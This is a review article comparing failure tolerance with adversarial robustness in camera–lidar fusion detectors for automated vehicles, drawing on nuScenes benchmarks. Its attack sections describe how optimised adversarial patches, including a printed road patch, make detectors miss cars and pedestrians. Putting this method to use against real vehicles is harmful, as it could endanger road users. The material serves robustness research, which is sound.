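# Whether tolerance of sensor failure predicts robustness to attack in camera–lidar fusion detectors

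## How camera–lidar detectors combine sensors and how they are tested

A camera–lidar fusion detector is a neural network that locates and classifies road objects in three dimensions, using camera images and lidar range measurements. A lidar measures distance by timing the return of its own laser pulses. Many automated vehicles combine the two sensors to locate the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around them. Using both usually improves accuracy, and many engineers also expect it to improve safety, since one sensor can still supply evidence when the other fails.

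Researchers test that expectation by removing or degrading a sensor, or by attacking one. The two kinds of test gave very different results for a detector named TransFusion. In *TransFusion*, Bai, Hu and colleagues (2022) set the image features from all six cameras to zero, and the detector's mean average precision, the usual accuracy score, fell from 65.6% to 61.7%. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the cameras working, left the lidar data unchanged, and digitally added a patterned square, one metre on a side, to the back of a car. The detector's average confidence in that car fell from 0.655 to 0.070, well below the 0.3 they require to count a detection.

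A detector can perform nearly as well without cameras as with them and still miss a car because of what appears in a camera image. It is an open question whether good results with missing sensors give any reason to expect good results under attack.

### What the sensors measure and what the detector outputs

A camera records colour, edges and light, which are enough to recognise an object and locate it in the image, but its distance is hard to recover. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) explain in *nuScenes* that lidar measures positions in space very accurately, but its points are sparse and carry little information about what an object is. The lidar on their test cars was accurate to about two centimetres at ranges up to 70 metres, but had only 32 beams.

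Their early results show the trade. A lidar-only detector, PointPillars, scored 68.4% on cars against 47.8% for a camera-only one, MonoDIS. On bicycles, which are thin and return few laser points, PointPillars managed 1.1% and MonoDIS 24.5%. (MonoDIS also saw rare classes more often in training, so the sensor does not explain the whole bicycle gap.)

These figures come from nuScenes, the dataset used in most research on fusion detectors. It contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, recorded with six cameras, one lidar and five radars. Annotators drew 3D boxes around objects in two frames per second. Developers usually report results on a validation set of 150 scenes, which holds 6,019 labelled frames and roughly 122,000 objects within range, according to *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026).

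For each object it finds, a detector outputs a box (position, size, heading and speed), a class such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a detection score, which is the detector's confidence in that object from 0 to 1.

Mean average precision (mAP) summarises all the boxes at once. The benchmark counts a box as correct if its centre lies close enough, on the ground plane, to the centre of a real object of the same class. It then works down the boxes from the highest detection score to the lowest. At each step it computes precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) and recall (the share of real objects found so far). Average precision, AP, is the normalised area under the resulting curve, leaving out the stretch where either quantity is below 10%. The benchmark repeats this for ten classes *c* and four matching distances *d* (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres) and takes the mean:

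mAP = (1/40) × Σ AP(*c*, *d*)

The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds a measure of how well the detector describes the objects it does find:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))]

The sum covers five average errors, in position, size, heading, speed and attributes (such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing). PointPillars and MonoDIS had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. Speed error explains nearly all of the gap. MonoDIS had an average speed error of 1.55 metres per second, above the cap of 1, so it got no points for speed. PointPillars had an error of 0.32 and got 6.8 points.

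Both scores are averages over a very large number of objects, so missing one car among 122,000 does not noticeably change either. Because an attacker may want only one car to be missed, attack studies often report the detection score of one target.

### One car through a fusion network

Suppose there is a car 20 metres ahead. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector that is a good example of how such a car is detected, because its steps are easy to separate.

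Two encoders first process the camera and lidar data separately. The image encoder reduces each image to a grid of 32 by 88 cells and computes a feature for each cell, a list of numbers that summarises what is visible there. The lidar encoder groups the laser points into cells of space 7.5 centimetres wide and computes features for those cells.

The network must now place the two sets of features in the same coordinate system. An image feature has a direction but no distance, so the network predicts a probability for each of 118 possible distances along the line of sight, from 1 to 60 metres. It places a copy of the feature at every distance, scaled by the probability. With six cameras, this produces about two million points per frame. The network then gathers these points into a bird's-eye view, a grid of the ground seen from above. If the depth prediction is good, most of the camera's information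 about the car lands about 20 metres out. Placing the lidar features on the same grid is simpler, because the network just flattens them vertically.

The network then joins the camera and lidar features at each grid cell end to end (concatenation) and passes the result through convolutional layers, which mix neighbouring cells and partly compensate for misplacement caused by wrong depths. A detection head produces a heatmap for each class, with peaks where object centres probably are, and estimates each object's size, heading and speed.

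Engineers call this feature-level fusion. After the merging step, the network no longer has a separate lidar result for the car. Cheng and colleagues illustrate the consequence with a one-layer toy network, in which each fused feature *c*ᵢ is a weighted sum of image and lidar features. If a patch shifts one image feature by Δ, then *c*ᵢ becomes *c*ᵢ + *w*ᵢΔ, where *w*ᵢ is the trained weight on that image feature. Every fused feature with a nonzero weight changes, although the lidar features stay the same. The toy model shows only that a change in the camera input can alter the fused features. The size of the effect depends on the weights, and there would be no effect if the network ignored the affected image feature.

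Decision-level fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then merges the outputs. *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CLOCs, which pairs 2D boxes from images with 3D boxes from lidar and revises the confidence scores. A patch can corrupt the camera's list of boxes while the lidar's list reaches the merging step intact, but the outcome still depends on how much weight the merging rule gives each list. A mismatch between the lists can also signal a problem, but as Cheng and colleagues point out, it doesn't show which sensor to trust. They noted in 2023 that the open driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware used decision-level fusion, whereas the most accurate research detectors mostly merged features.

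Five feature-level detectors recur in both kinds of test.

- TransFusion starts from a set of object queries, which are candidate objects that it places mainly where the lidar features suggest something is present (the full version also takes hints from the images). It predicts a first box for each query from lidar alone, then projects the box into the camera image and draws on the image features around it.
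- BEVFusion from MIT is the detector of Liu and colleagues described above. Its developers train the whole network together, cameras included.
- BEVFusion from Peking University is a different model with the same name and a similar plan, by Liang, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFusion*. They train the camera and lidar streams separately before joining them, add a module that reweights the merged features, and aim for a design in which neither stream fails when the other does.
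- DeepInteraction, by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepInteraction*, never merges the sensors into one representation. It keeps an image version and a lidar version of the scene, lets them exchange information, and refines each candidate box by consulting them in turn.
- CMT, introduced in *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), labels image and lidar features with 3D coordinates and lets its object queries draw on both sets at once. Its developers train it with modality dropout, which means they randomly remove a whole sensor during training so that the network learns to work without it.

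### Benign failure and attack

Fog, a dead camera and a misaligned lidar are benign failures because nobody chose them to make the detector err. In an attack, someone chooses the input for that purpose. The input itself may look the same in both cases. For example, a black image is a benign failure if it comes from a broken cable, but an attack if someone produced it by blinding the camera.

Benchmarks of benign failure simulate such faults. Beemelmanns and colleagues apply ten of them to nuScenes, including darkness, snow, missing camera frames and lost lidar beams, at three levels of severity. They divide the score under each fault by the clean score to get the retained score, where 1 means no loss. With all its cameras blanked, TransFusion's mAP fell from 65.6 to 61.7, a retained score of about 0.94. Benchmark designers choose the faults and their severity, but they do not search for the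 version that hurts a particular model most.

An attacker does this within limits, and the attack set is every input those limits allow. For the patch on the car, the set contains every way of colouring that square, with the lidar data and the rest of the image unchanged. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) also uses a different attack set, in which every pixel may change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255.

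With *I* for the images, *L* for the lidar data and *M* for whatever measure of performance the study uses, the two quantities are:

failure tolerance = average of *M*(faulty *I*, *L*) over faults, divided by *M*(*I*, *L*)

attack robustness = lowest *M*(*I*′, *L*) over all *I*′ in the attack set

These formulas are for camera faults and camera attacks; the lidar versions swap the roles of the two sensors. One formula is an average and the other a minimum, which gives some reason to doubt that their values will be correlated.

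Attackers can't try every possible pattern, so they search for one that works. In a white-box attack, they have full knowledge of the model, including its weights. They use this to calculate how changing each pixel of the patch would lower the detection score, then make a small change and repeat. Cheng and colleagues optimise a single pattern over many frames of a drive and test it on later frames, so it has to keep working as the car moves. They use object patches, which go on the object to be hidden, and scene patches, which go on background such as the road and are meant to hide nearby objects.

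White-box access is a strong assumption about the attacker, though stolen or open-source models can make it realistic. It is also a better test of robustness, because a weaker attacker may miss failures. A pattern that works proves the weakness is real, but the search may find nothing because it was done poorly. Measured attack robustness is therefore an upper limit on the true figure.

### Four meanings of "predicts"

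Caesar and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that several kinds of sensor provide redundancy against "sabotage, failure, adverse conditions and blind spots". Listing sabotage and failure together could imply that protection against one also protects against the other. The claim that failure tolerance predicts attack robustness could mean at least four things, each of which needs different evidence.

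| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee: tolerance ensures robustness | A proof that, for a stated attack set, a high retained score rules out missed objects | One detector with a high retained score that misses an object under attack |
| Level: fusion beats single sensors on both | Fusion detectors lose less than single-sensor ones, both under faults and under the same attack | An attack under which a single-sensor detector does as well or better |
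| Ranking: the same detectors come out best on both | Six detectors fall in much the same order with cameras missing and under camera attack | The two orders are unrelated or reversed |
| Training: practice for one improves the other | Of two otherwise identical detectors, the one with modality dropout is also harder to attack | The dropout version copes better with a lost sensor and is just as easy to attack |

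The TransFusion contrast counts against the guarantee, which a single counterexample can disprove. It does not refute the other three claims, because one case is very weak evidence about a tendency.

A claim that fusion detectors are more robust must specify which detectors they are compared with. Zhu and colleagues found that two fusion detectors lost less performance than camera-only detectors under ordinary image corruption and small adversarial changes to the images. In those tests, the fusion detectors still had clean lidar data to use. The comparison with a lidar-only detector comes out differently, because a pattern that only cameras can detect cannot affect a detector without cameras.

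For rankings the difficulty is numbers. With five or six detectors, a partial match between two orders can easily come about by chance.

Testing the training claim requires an experiment that changes only the training. CMT does well on the benchmark of Beemelmanns and colleagues, but it differs from the other detectors in both design and training, so this result cannot isolate the effect of modality dropout. The benefit of dropout may not even carry over from one benign condition to another. In *CCF* (2026), removing a whole sensor during training, as CMT does, brought only limited gains in tests on rain, night driving and a different city.

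### What a fair comparison needs

The opening contrast is a useful illustration but a poor experiment, partly because the two studies tested different trained weights. For their camera-loss test, Bai and colleagues used a version of TransFusion with shortened training and an image encoder called DLA34. Cheng and colleagues attacked a published version with a ResNet encoder. The difference in encoders could matter a good deal, because when Cheng and colleagues retrained the MIT version of BEVFusion with a ResNet in place of its original encoder, the regions of the image open to attack shrank towards the objects.

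For tolerance of a failure to predict robustness to an attack, both should also affect the same sensor. Liang and colleagues base their claim of robustness mainly on tests with damaged lidar data, which show how well camera data can compensate. A patch on a car makes the camera data misleading instead, so the detector's robustness depends on whether the lidar data can outweigh it.

Studies also differ in which objects they score and which metrics they use. There is no way to convert between a 3.9-point fall in mAP across a validation set and a 0.585 fall in one car's detection score. Even mAP and NDS can differ widely for the same failure. When Liang and colleagues left a camera-only detector, DETR3D, with only its front camera, it kept about 9% of its mAP and 47% of its NDS. A cleaner test would record one car's detection score in the same frames with normal images, with blank images and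 with the patch. If the detector still finds the car with blank images but misses it with the patch, the content of the image caused the miss.

Finally, the attack has to suit the detector, or a vulnerable detector may look robust. Cheng and colleagues put a patch on the road and found that it hid nearby objects from the Peking University BEVFusion but did not affect DeepInteraction. When they moved the patch onto a vehicle, DeepInteraction failed as well.

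## Performance when a sensor is missing or degraded

Researchers measure failure tolerance by damaging a standard dataset in fixed ways and running existing detectors on the damaged copy. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early test of this kind, nuScenes-R, which simulates seven faults: partial lidar coverage, objects that return no laser points, missing cameras, mud on the lenses, misaligned cameras, frozen camera frames, and frozen lidar frames.

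Yu and colleagues compute one retained score per detector by averaging over the severities of each fault and then over the faults, so a fault with three severities has the same weight as a fault with one.

TransFusion had the highest retained mAP of the three fusion detectors tested, at 0.79, but that figure depends heavily on which faults are included and how severe they are. It matches the average of only six faults, four of them on the camera side. Adding the omitted fault, in which objects return no laser points and TransFusion scored 34.6, lowers the average to 0.75. The score for limited lidar coverage, 20.3, comes from a lidar that still covers 120 degrees. With no laser points at all, TransFusion detected nothing, and replacing the 20.3 with that zero lowers the average further to only 0.71, so a detector can have a fairly high average even if it fails completely without lidar.

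Dividing by the clean score can mislead too. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes results for a stripped-down variant of the MoME detector, whose clean mAP was only 33.4. The variant's retained score was 1.13 because its average mAP was higher under faults than on clean data. The full detector's retained score was 0.805, yet its average mAP under faults was about 57, against 38 for the variant.

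### Losing cameras

The harshest camera test in nuScenes-R leaves only the front camera working. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 64.4, a retained score of 0.96. PointAugmenting's fell from 46.9 to 31.6 (0.67), and MVX-Net's fell from 61.0 to 17.5 (0.29). PointAugmenting and MVX-Net are earlier designs that attach image information to individual laser points.

CenterPoint, a detector that uses only lidar, scored 56.8 on the same scenes, so the lidar points alone were enough to find most of what MVX-Net missed. MVX-Net had presumably learned to depend on image information alongside the points and could not use them properly without it.

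Averaging also makes this result look less severe. The benchmark's summary lists 32.7 for MVX-Net with missing cameras, which is the mean of 17.5 and the 47.8 it scored when only the front camera was missing. Results also vary by dataset. On Waymo, another collection of driving scenes, MVX-Net scored 54.3 with only the front camera left, down from 59.7. The score a detector retains on one dataset may therefore not carry over to a car with different sensors.

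MultiCorrupt, the 2024 benchmark from Beemelmanns and colleagues, has a gentler camera test that drops each camera frame with a probability of 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on severity. Even at 60%, all six cameras are missing at once in only about 5% of cases. The table gives the retained NDS of five detectors in that test, in a test that cuts the lidar from 32 beams to 16, 8 or 4, and across all ten corruptions.

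| Detector | Missing cameras | Fewer lidar beams | All ten corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.985 | 0.633 | 0.824 |
| CMT | 0.974 | 0.786 | 0.865 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.974 | 0.676 | 0.830 |
| SparseFusion | 0.954 | 0.689 | 0.834 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.842 | 0.655 | 0.795 |

TransFusion ranks first when cameras are missing and last when the lidar has fewer beams. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this weakness to its object queries, the candidate objects that it places using lidar alone. If the lidar misses an object, the later camera step has no candidate to improve. The same design probably helps when cameras fail, because the lidar has already placed the candidates.

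They attribute CMT's overall lead to its modality dropout and to its separation of camera and lidar features, so that damage to one set leaves the other intact. SparseFusion runs nearly independent detection branches for the two sensors and exchanges little information between them. DeepInteraction did worst, which they attribute to the early and equal exchange between its camera and lidar representations, since noise in either can spread to the other.

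These explanations are plausible, but the benchmark did not test them. The five detectors also differ in image encoder and resolution, and nobody changed one feature at a time. The benchmark paper says that the effect of modality dropout needs more analysis before anyone assumes it works across architectures.

### Tolerance that comes from relying little on the camera

Yu and colleagues were surprised by how well TransFusion performed with camera faults. They suggested that it had little performance to lose, because adding cameras had improved its NDS by only about 1.5 points.

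The arithmetic is simple. Suppose the cameras add *G* points to a detector's clean score *P*, and that losing them merely takes those points away. Then

retained score = (*P* − *G*) / *P* = 1 − *G*/*P*

A small *G* guarantees a high retained score, regardless of how the network handles missing data. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) compares published detectors and lists 65.1% mAP for a lidar-only version of TransFusion and 67.5% for the full version. These figures give a *G* of 2.4 points and a predicted retained score of 0.96, which matches the nuScenes-R result with one camera remaining.

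The explanation works less well when all the cameras fail. When Park and colleagues blanked all six images, TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 61.6. This 5.3-point loss is more than twice what the cameras had added, and it leaves the detector below its lidar-only version. The comparison is rough because the two versions are separately trained networks. But it suggests that the blank images did some harm beyond the loss of camera information, because the network kept using image features that had nothing in them.

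The cause of a similar loss in the MIT BEVFusion is easier to identify. In *SB-BEVFUSION*, Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) froze the model's camera and lidar encoders and retrained only the later stages, on a mixture of examples with both sensors, lidar alone and cameras alone. Without cameras, the original scored 56.4% mAP and the retrained version 64.5%. Because the encoders were unchanged, the lidar features must already have contained enough information for the higher score, but the original fusion stage could not make full use of them when the camera features were missing.

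A high retained score can thus come from a network that copes well with missing images, or from cameras that add little on average. Either way, the images could still have a large effect on the detection of a single car. The camera and lidar agree about most objects, so a network could rely heavily on image features and still gain little from them overall. An average gain of 2.4 points could also be the net result of many individual detections changing, some for the better and some for the worse. This may partly explain why TransFusion can tolerate blank cameras and still miss a car because of an adversarial patch.

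### Losing the lidar

All three fusion detectors in the original nuScenes-R tests scored 0 when they received no lidar points, although their cameras worked normally. Yu and colleagues concluded that these designs used lidar as the main sensor and the camera as an accessory. They sensibly proposed that when one sensor fails, a fusion detector should do at least as well as a detector built for the working sensor alone.

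Park and colleagues later tested a larger group of detectors on nuScenes-R, including cases where either sensor was lost completely. Some of their results follow, in mAP, with retained scores in brackets.

| Detector | Clean | No cameras | No lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 (0.92) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 67.9 | 56.2 (0.83) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 68.5 | 58.8 (0.86) | 0.2 (0.00) |
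| DeepInteraction | 69.9 | 53.9 (0.77) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 (0.84) | 0.0 (0.00) |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 (0.91) | 35.0 (0.55) |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 (0.88) | 38.3 (0.54) |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.6 (0.89) | 42.5 (0.60) |

The detectors in the first five rows keep at least three quarters of their mAP without cameras but essentially none without lidar. They include the Peking University BEVFusion, whose developers had set out to prevent this dependence on lidar. UniBEV, CMT and MoME, which were built or trained with missing sensors in mind, keep more than half of their mAP without lidar.

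The reason for the collapse varies with the design. *CrossRay3D* (2025) attributes TransFusion's collapse to its two-stage structure, which starts from lidar. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) attributes the collapse of detectors like BEVFusion, which join the two sets of features on a grid, to what the network learns in training. According to the paper, the network learns to rely on lidar because it is the more informative sensor, and never develops a usable way of detecting objects from images alone. When the lidar features turn to zeros, the joined features are unlike any the later layers received in training.

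To keep detection working without lidar, Grace-BEV adds a camera-only pathway and trains it before the network learns to combine the sensors. When added to three detectors that had scored 0.0 mAP without lidar, Grace-BEV raised the best score to 34.7.

MoME is a mixture-of-experts detector with three specialised decoders, one for camera features, one for lidar features and one for both. For each candidate object, a small routing network uses the nearby features to pick a decoder. Park and colleagues trained the router to pick the decoder that matched the working sensors, removing the cameras in a third of the examples and the lidar in another third.

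The router usually sent candidates to the decoder that matched the working sensors. On clean data, it sent 94% of candidates to the decoder that reads both sensors. With the cameras off, it sent all of them to the lidar decoder, and with the lidar off, it sent 92% to the camera decoder.

Tolerating the loss of either sensor often involves a trade-off. Essl and colleagues' retrained BEVFusion scored 64.5% mAP on lidar alone but only 20.0% on cameras alone. Its camera-only score was much higher than the original BEVFusion's 1.1% but lower than UniBEV's 35.0%. UniBEV scored lower than the retrained BEVFusion on lidar alone (58.2%) and with both sensors (64.2%, against 67.4%).

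MambaFusion (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) does better all round. Its clean mAP is 74.9, and it keeps about 64 points without cameras (85.2%) and about 50 without lidar (67.3%). Its developers used modality dropout, and it also draws on eight successive frames, which may help it make up for the missing lidar.

The best recent detectors meet Yu and colleagues' standard for surviving the loss of lidar. Without lidar, MoME scores slightly above the 41.7% mAP of BEVFormer, a well-known camera-only detector, and MambaFusion scores well above it. Even so, MambaFusion loses a third of its mAP and MoME loses two fifths. Losing the cameras lowers mAP less but leaves the detectors just short of the standard. MoME, MambaFusion and the retrained BEVFusion all score between 63 and 65%, while the lidar-only TransFusion reaches 65.1%.

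All these figures should be read with caution, because reported scores for the same detector can differ widely. *ModalPatch* (Li, Ma and Li, 2026) reports that CMT, with its officially released weights, scored 0.26% mAP on cameras alone, whereas Park and colleagues had reported 38.3%. Both teams reported 35.0% for UniBEV, so a general difference in method probably doesn't fully explain the gap. They may have used different versions of CMT's weights or handled the missing data differently, since Li and colleagues replaced it with a block of zeros, whereas nuScenes-R removes the laser points. Whatever the cause, an engineer can't tell from a detector's name alone whether it will work without lidar.

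### Partial damage and faults in both sensors

Complete loss of a sensor is in some ways an easy case, because a blank input is easy to recognise. The retrained BEVFusion gained 8 points on lidar alone and 19 on cameras alone. On five kinds of corruption from MultiCorrupt, including fog, motion blur and misalignment, its average retained NDS was 0.768, against 0.749 for the original. This improvement was small partly because the model averages the camera and lidar features when both are available, and passes one set through unchanged when the other is missing. A camera in fog still counts as available, so its features go into the average as usual.

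MoME's router likewise sent 99% of candidates in fog and 95% in snow to the decoder that reads both sensors, much the same as in clear conditions. This may be reasonable in fog, where both sensors still carry useful information and MoME scored slightly higher than CMT. But the router was trained on examples in which a sensor was entirely absent, and damage that leaves the sensor running seldom changes which decoder it selects.

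Faults that affect both sensors are worse still. *MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six fusion detectors on 16 corruptions of nuScenes, six of which pair a camera fault with a separate lidar fault. Losing camera views, camera frames or some lidar returns alone had little effect, but losing camera data and lidar returns together seriously reduced performance. Reducing the number of lidar beams was harmful even with perfect images.

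*Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) reports the same pattern in separate tests. Every detector lost much more accuracy when the lidar data was damaged than when the images were, and lost the most when heavy fog, snow or motion blur affected both. Li and colleagues let each sensor drop out at random, independently of the other. At a drop rate of 50%, both sensors are missing a quarter of the time, and CMT's mAP fell from 70.1 to 27.2. Their add-on module, which predicts the missing features from the previous six frames, raised it to 44.2.

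CMT had the best average retained NDS in *MSC-Bench*, at 0.67, as it did in MultiCorrupt. The rest of the ranking differs between the two benchmarks. The MIT BEVFusion was third of five in MultiCorrupt but last in *MSC-Bench*, while TransFusion rose from fourth to second among the same five. Their clean scores are identical in both benchmarks, so the change probably comes from the choice of corruptions. Clean accuracy was also a poor guide to retained NDS. Is-Fusion, the sixth detector, had the highest clean NDS at 74.0, but its average retained NDS was only 0.62.

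If two tests of benign failure on the same dataset can rank the same detectors differently, failure tolerance depends on which failure is tested. Anyone using it to predict something else has to specify which failure they mean.

### What these tests sample

The preset faults in these benchmarks usually do not depend on what is in the scene, and never depend on the weights of the network under test. In MultiCorrupt, for example, snow falls at 5, 35 or 70 millimetres per hour, fog limits visibility to 300, 150 or 50 metres, and camera frames go missing at random. This is reasonable, since a real broken cable or snowstorm does not depend on the network either.

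A fault that looks severe may have little effect on a particular network. Random noise in the camera images, for example, lowered MambaFusion's mAP only from 74.9 to 74.6, according to Narayanan and colleagues, whereas losing the cameras lowered it by about 11 points. The noise disturbs the whole image but doesn't push the network towards any particular mistake.

Newer detectors are still trained with this view of failure in mind. Zhao and colleagues observe that many robust fusion methods focus on predefined corruptions or the loss of a whole sensor. Their own detector, published in September 2026, uses a router to choose a camera, lidar or combined branch for each candidate object, much as MoME does, and also takes account of weather and light. They too trained the router on simulated damage and dropout, and their main robustness test covers snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight.

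Averaging also hides how the losses are spread among objects. When TransFusion retains 0.985 of its NDS with missing cameras, the lost 1.5% could come from slightly worse boxes everywhere or from a few objects that the detector misses entirely. The benchmarks do not report which. The difference may not matter much to an engineer comparing sensor suites, but it would matter for safety, since a missed object could be a pedestrian.

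The nuScenes-R test that deletes laser points from objects comes closest to measuring how detectors handle individual objects. Yu and colleagues removed each object's points with a probability of 50% and left the images unchanged, so the cameras could still see every object. TransFusion's mAP fell from 66.9 to 34.6, which suggests that it missed most of the objects without laser points. When Park and colleagues repeated the test, CMT's mAP fell only from 70.3 to 66.7 and MoME's from 71.2 to 67.0. But the test selects objects at random, and its result is again an average over the whole validation set.

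## Attacks on detectors that tolerate camera loss

TransFusion, DeepInteraction and the two BEVFusions all keep at least three quarters of their mAP without cameras, and researchers have attacked all four through the cameras. Most of the evidence comes from two 2023 studies, one by Cheng and colleagues and the other by Zhu and colleagues. Each tested both random degradation and deliberate attack on the same detectors, so its results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers.

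### Random pixels and optimised patches

Cheng and colleagues first measured how much fusion detectors depend on each sensor. On a small part of nuScenes, they set randomly chosen pixels to random values and, in a separate run, moved randomly chosen lidar points to random positions. Changing the pixels did much less harm than moving the points.

They also collected published scores for detectors trained with and without cameras. Cameras added 8.8 points of mAP to the MIT BEVFusion, 4.5 to UVTR (a detector that places image and lidar features in a shared 3D grid), 3.4 to TransFusion and 3.0 to the Peking University BEVFusion. DeepInteraction gained only 0.7 points, from 69.2% to 69.9%.

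Cameras therefore seem to contribute little, and Cheng and colleagues expected that attacking through them might be difficult. But the random-pixel test is weak evidence on that point, because nobody chose those pixel values to lower a detection score. In a patch attack, someone does. If *M* is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and *p* is the patch as the camera would see it, the attacked image is

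*I*′ = (1 − *M*) × *I* + *M* × *p*

The attacker looks for the colours that minimise

loss = average of *s*(*I*′, *L*)² over the training frames

where *s* is the detection score of the object to be hidden, or of every detected object if the patch lies on the road. The lidar data *L* stay as recorded.

Cheng and colleagues adjust the patch's colours 1,000 times, each time drawing it into five frames in the correct perspective. They also vary its brightness, contrast and saturation at random, so that it does not depend on exact colours, which printing or a change of light would alter. Making one patch takes about three hours on a single graphics card.

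### Object-sensitive and globally sensitive detectors

An attacker also has to decide where to put the patch. To find the most vulnerable parts of an image, Cheng and colleagues optimise a change to the whole image together with a mask that sets how strongly the change applies at each point. They minimise the detection scores and the mask values together, so the mask values stay high only where changing the image lowers the scores.

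They call a detector object-sensitive if the mask is, on average, more than three times as bright on objects as on the background. Otherwise the detector is globally sensitive, meaning changes to the road or a wall can also hide objects. The threshold of three is a choice, but the two groups' heatmaps look clearly different. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and PointAugmenting are object-sensitive, as is BEVFormer, a camera-only detector included for comparison. Both detectors named BEVFusion are globally sensitive.

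The road test used one nuScenes scene in which the recording car waits at a traffic light. They placed a 2 by 2.5 metre patch on the road seven metres ahead of the car, optimised it on the first 245 frames and tested it on the other 245. The object test used another scene, in which the recording car follows a vehicle. They put the one-metre square described earlier on the rear of that vehicle, covering about a ninth of it.

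| Detector | mAP in the scene, without and with road patch | Target's detection score, without and with object patch |
|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.758 → 0.759 | 0.655 → 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 → 0.808 | 0.658 → 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 → 0.862 | 0.894 → 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 → 0.716 | 0.734 → 0.177 |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.886 → 0.553 | 0.714 → 0.219 |
| BEVFusion (Peking University) | 0.824 → 0.353 | 0.712 → 0.168 |
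| BEVFormer (camera only) | 0.519 → 0.514 | 0.955 → 0.095 |

The road patch badly degraded the two BEVFusion detectors' performance but barely affected the others. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242 with the Peking University BEVFusion and from 0.989 to 0.337 with the MIT one.

The object patch worked on every detector. Across the six fusion detectors, the target's mean score fell from 0.728 to 0.156, and each detector's average fell below the 0.3 needed to count as a detection. The mAP for other objects in the scene hardly changed (0.954 before, 0.955 after).

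The clearest example is DeepInteraction, which gains less than one point of mAP from its cameras but lost 83% of the car's detection score in a camera-only attack. Lidar also did little to protect TransFusion, which lost 89% of the score, compared with 90% for BEVFormer, which uses only cameras.

The tables compare a patched car only with an unpatched one, so they do not show how much of the loss any brightly coloured square would cause. The road test partly addresses this, since a large coloured rectangle on the road had no effect on four of the six fusion detectors. But a square on the car covers part of the object, which could have a larger effect.

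### Why the road patch worked on only two detectors

Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the image encoder. Both BEVFusion models use a Swin Transformer, which lets widely separated parts of an image influence one another's features. TransFusion, DeepInteraction, UVTR and BEVFormer use a ResNet, a convolutional network that combines small neighbourhoods, usually three pixels by three. With a Swin Transformer, a patch on the road can more easily change the features of a pedestrian some distance away.

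Their best evidence is the retrained MIT BEVFusion. Its vulnerable regions shrank towards the objects when they replaced its encoder with a ResNet. This is a better test than comparing separate detectors because the fusion design stayed the same. However, they compared only the heatmaps of the two versions and gave no road-patch result for the retrained one.

They recommend ResNet as the safer choice, which seems right for patches on the background but isn't clearly right for patches on objects. The three fusion detectors with ResNet encoders lost between 79% and 89% of the target's score, while the two BEVFusions lost 69% and 76%. The comparison covers only one car in one drive, so it may not hold generally, but it gives no reason to think that a ResNet protects a patched object.

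### The printed patch

Most of these results come from editing recorded images. Cheng and colleagues also printed a road patch designed to attack the Peking University BEVFusion and laid it on a closed road. They asked three people to stand where pedestrians stood in a nuScenes image, and photographed them with an iPhone 13 on a tripod. They then replaced the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames with these photographs, keeping the dataset's other camera views and lidar data.

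Without the patch, the three people had a mean detection score of 0.672, almost the same as the 0.673 of the original pedestrians, so the substitution itself had little effect. With the patch, the mean fell to 0.217. The pattern therefore still worked when printed and filmed outdoors with a cheap camera, but the experiment did not test a real pair of sensors, because the lidar data came from a different place and time, with no printed sheet on the road.

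The attack also had a short range. In a separate digital test, a larger patch of 3 by 5 metres cut the same detector's mAP by 59% to 71% at distances between 7 and 9 metres. At 9.5 metres it cut mAP by 9%, and at 10 metres by almost nothing. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because the patch covers fewer pixels when it is further away, but that alone seems unlikely to explain such a sharp drop within half a metre.

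Object patches worked from further away. In the driving simulator CARLA, a one-metre square patch lowered DeepInteraction's score for a car 15 metres ahead from 0.655 to 0.146. A half-metre square patch worked at 8 metres but had almost no effect at 15.

The attacker in these experiments needs full knowledge of the model, as well as camera and lidar recordings of the target vehicle or chosen junction made in advance. The main nuScenes results cover only two scenes, with 375 test frames in total, and each patch was tested on later frames from the same drive as its training frames. Cheng and colleagues did not attack a complete vehicle because of cost and safety. The scores therefore show that detectors can miss patched objects in many frames, but not how often a car would brake too late as a result.

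### Seven detectors under corruption and attack

Zhu and colleagues covered far more scenes, using the full nuScenes validation set. They tested TransFusion, the MIT BEVFusion and five camera-only detectors, and applied 12 image corruptions, all at medium severity, including noise, blur, brightness changes and compression damage.

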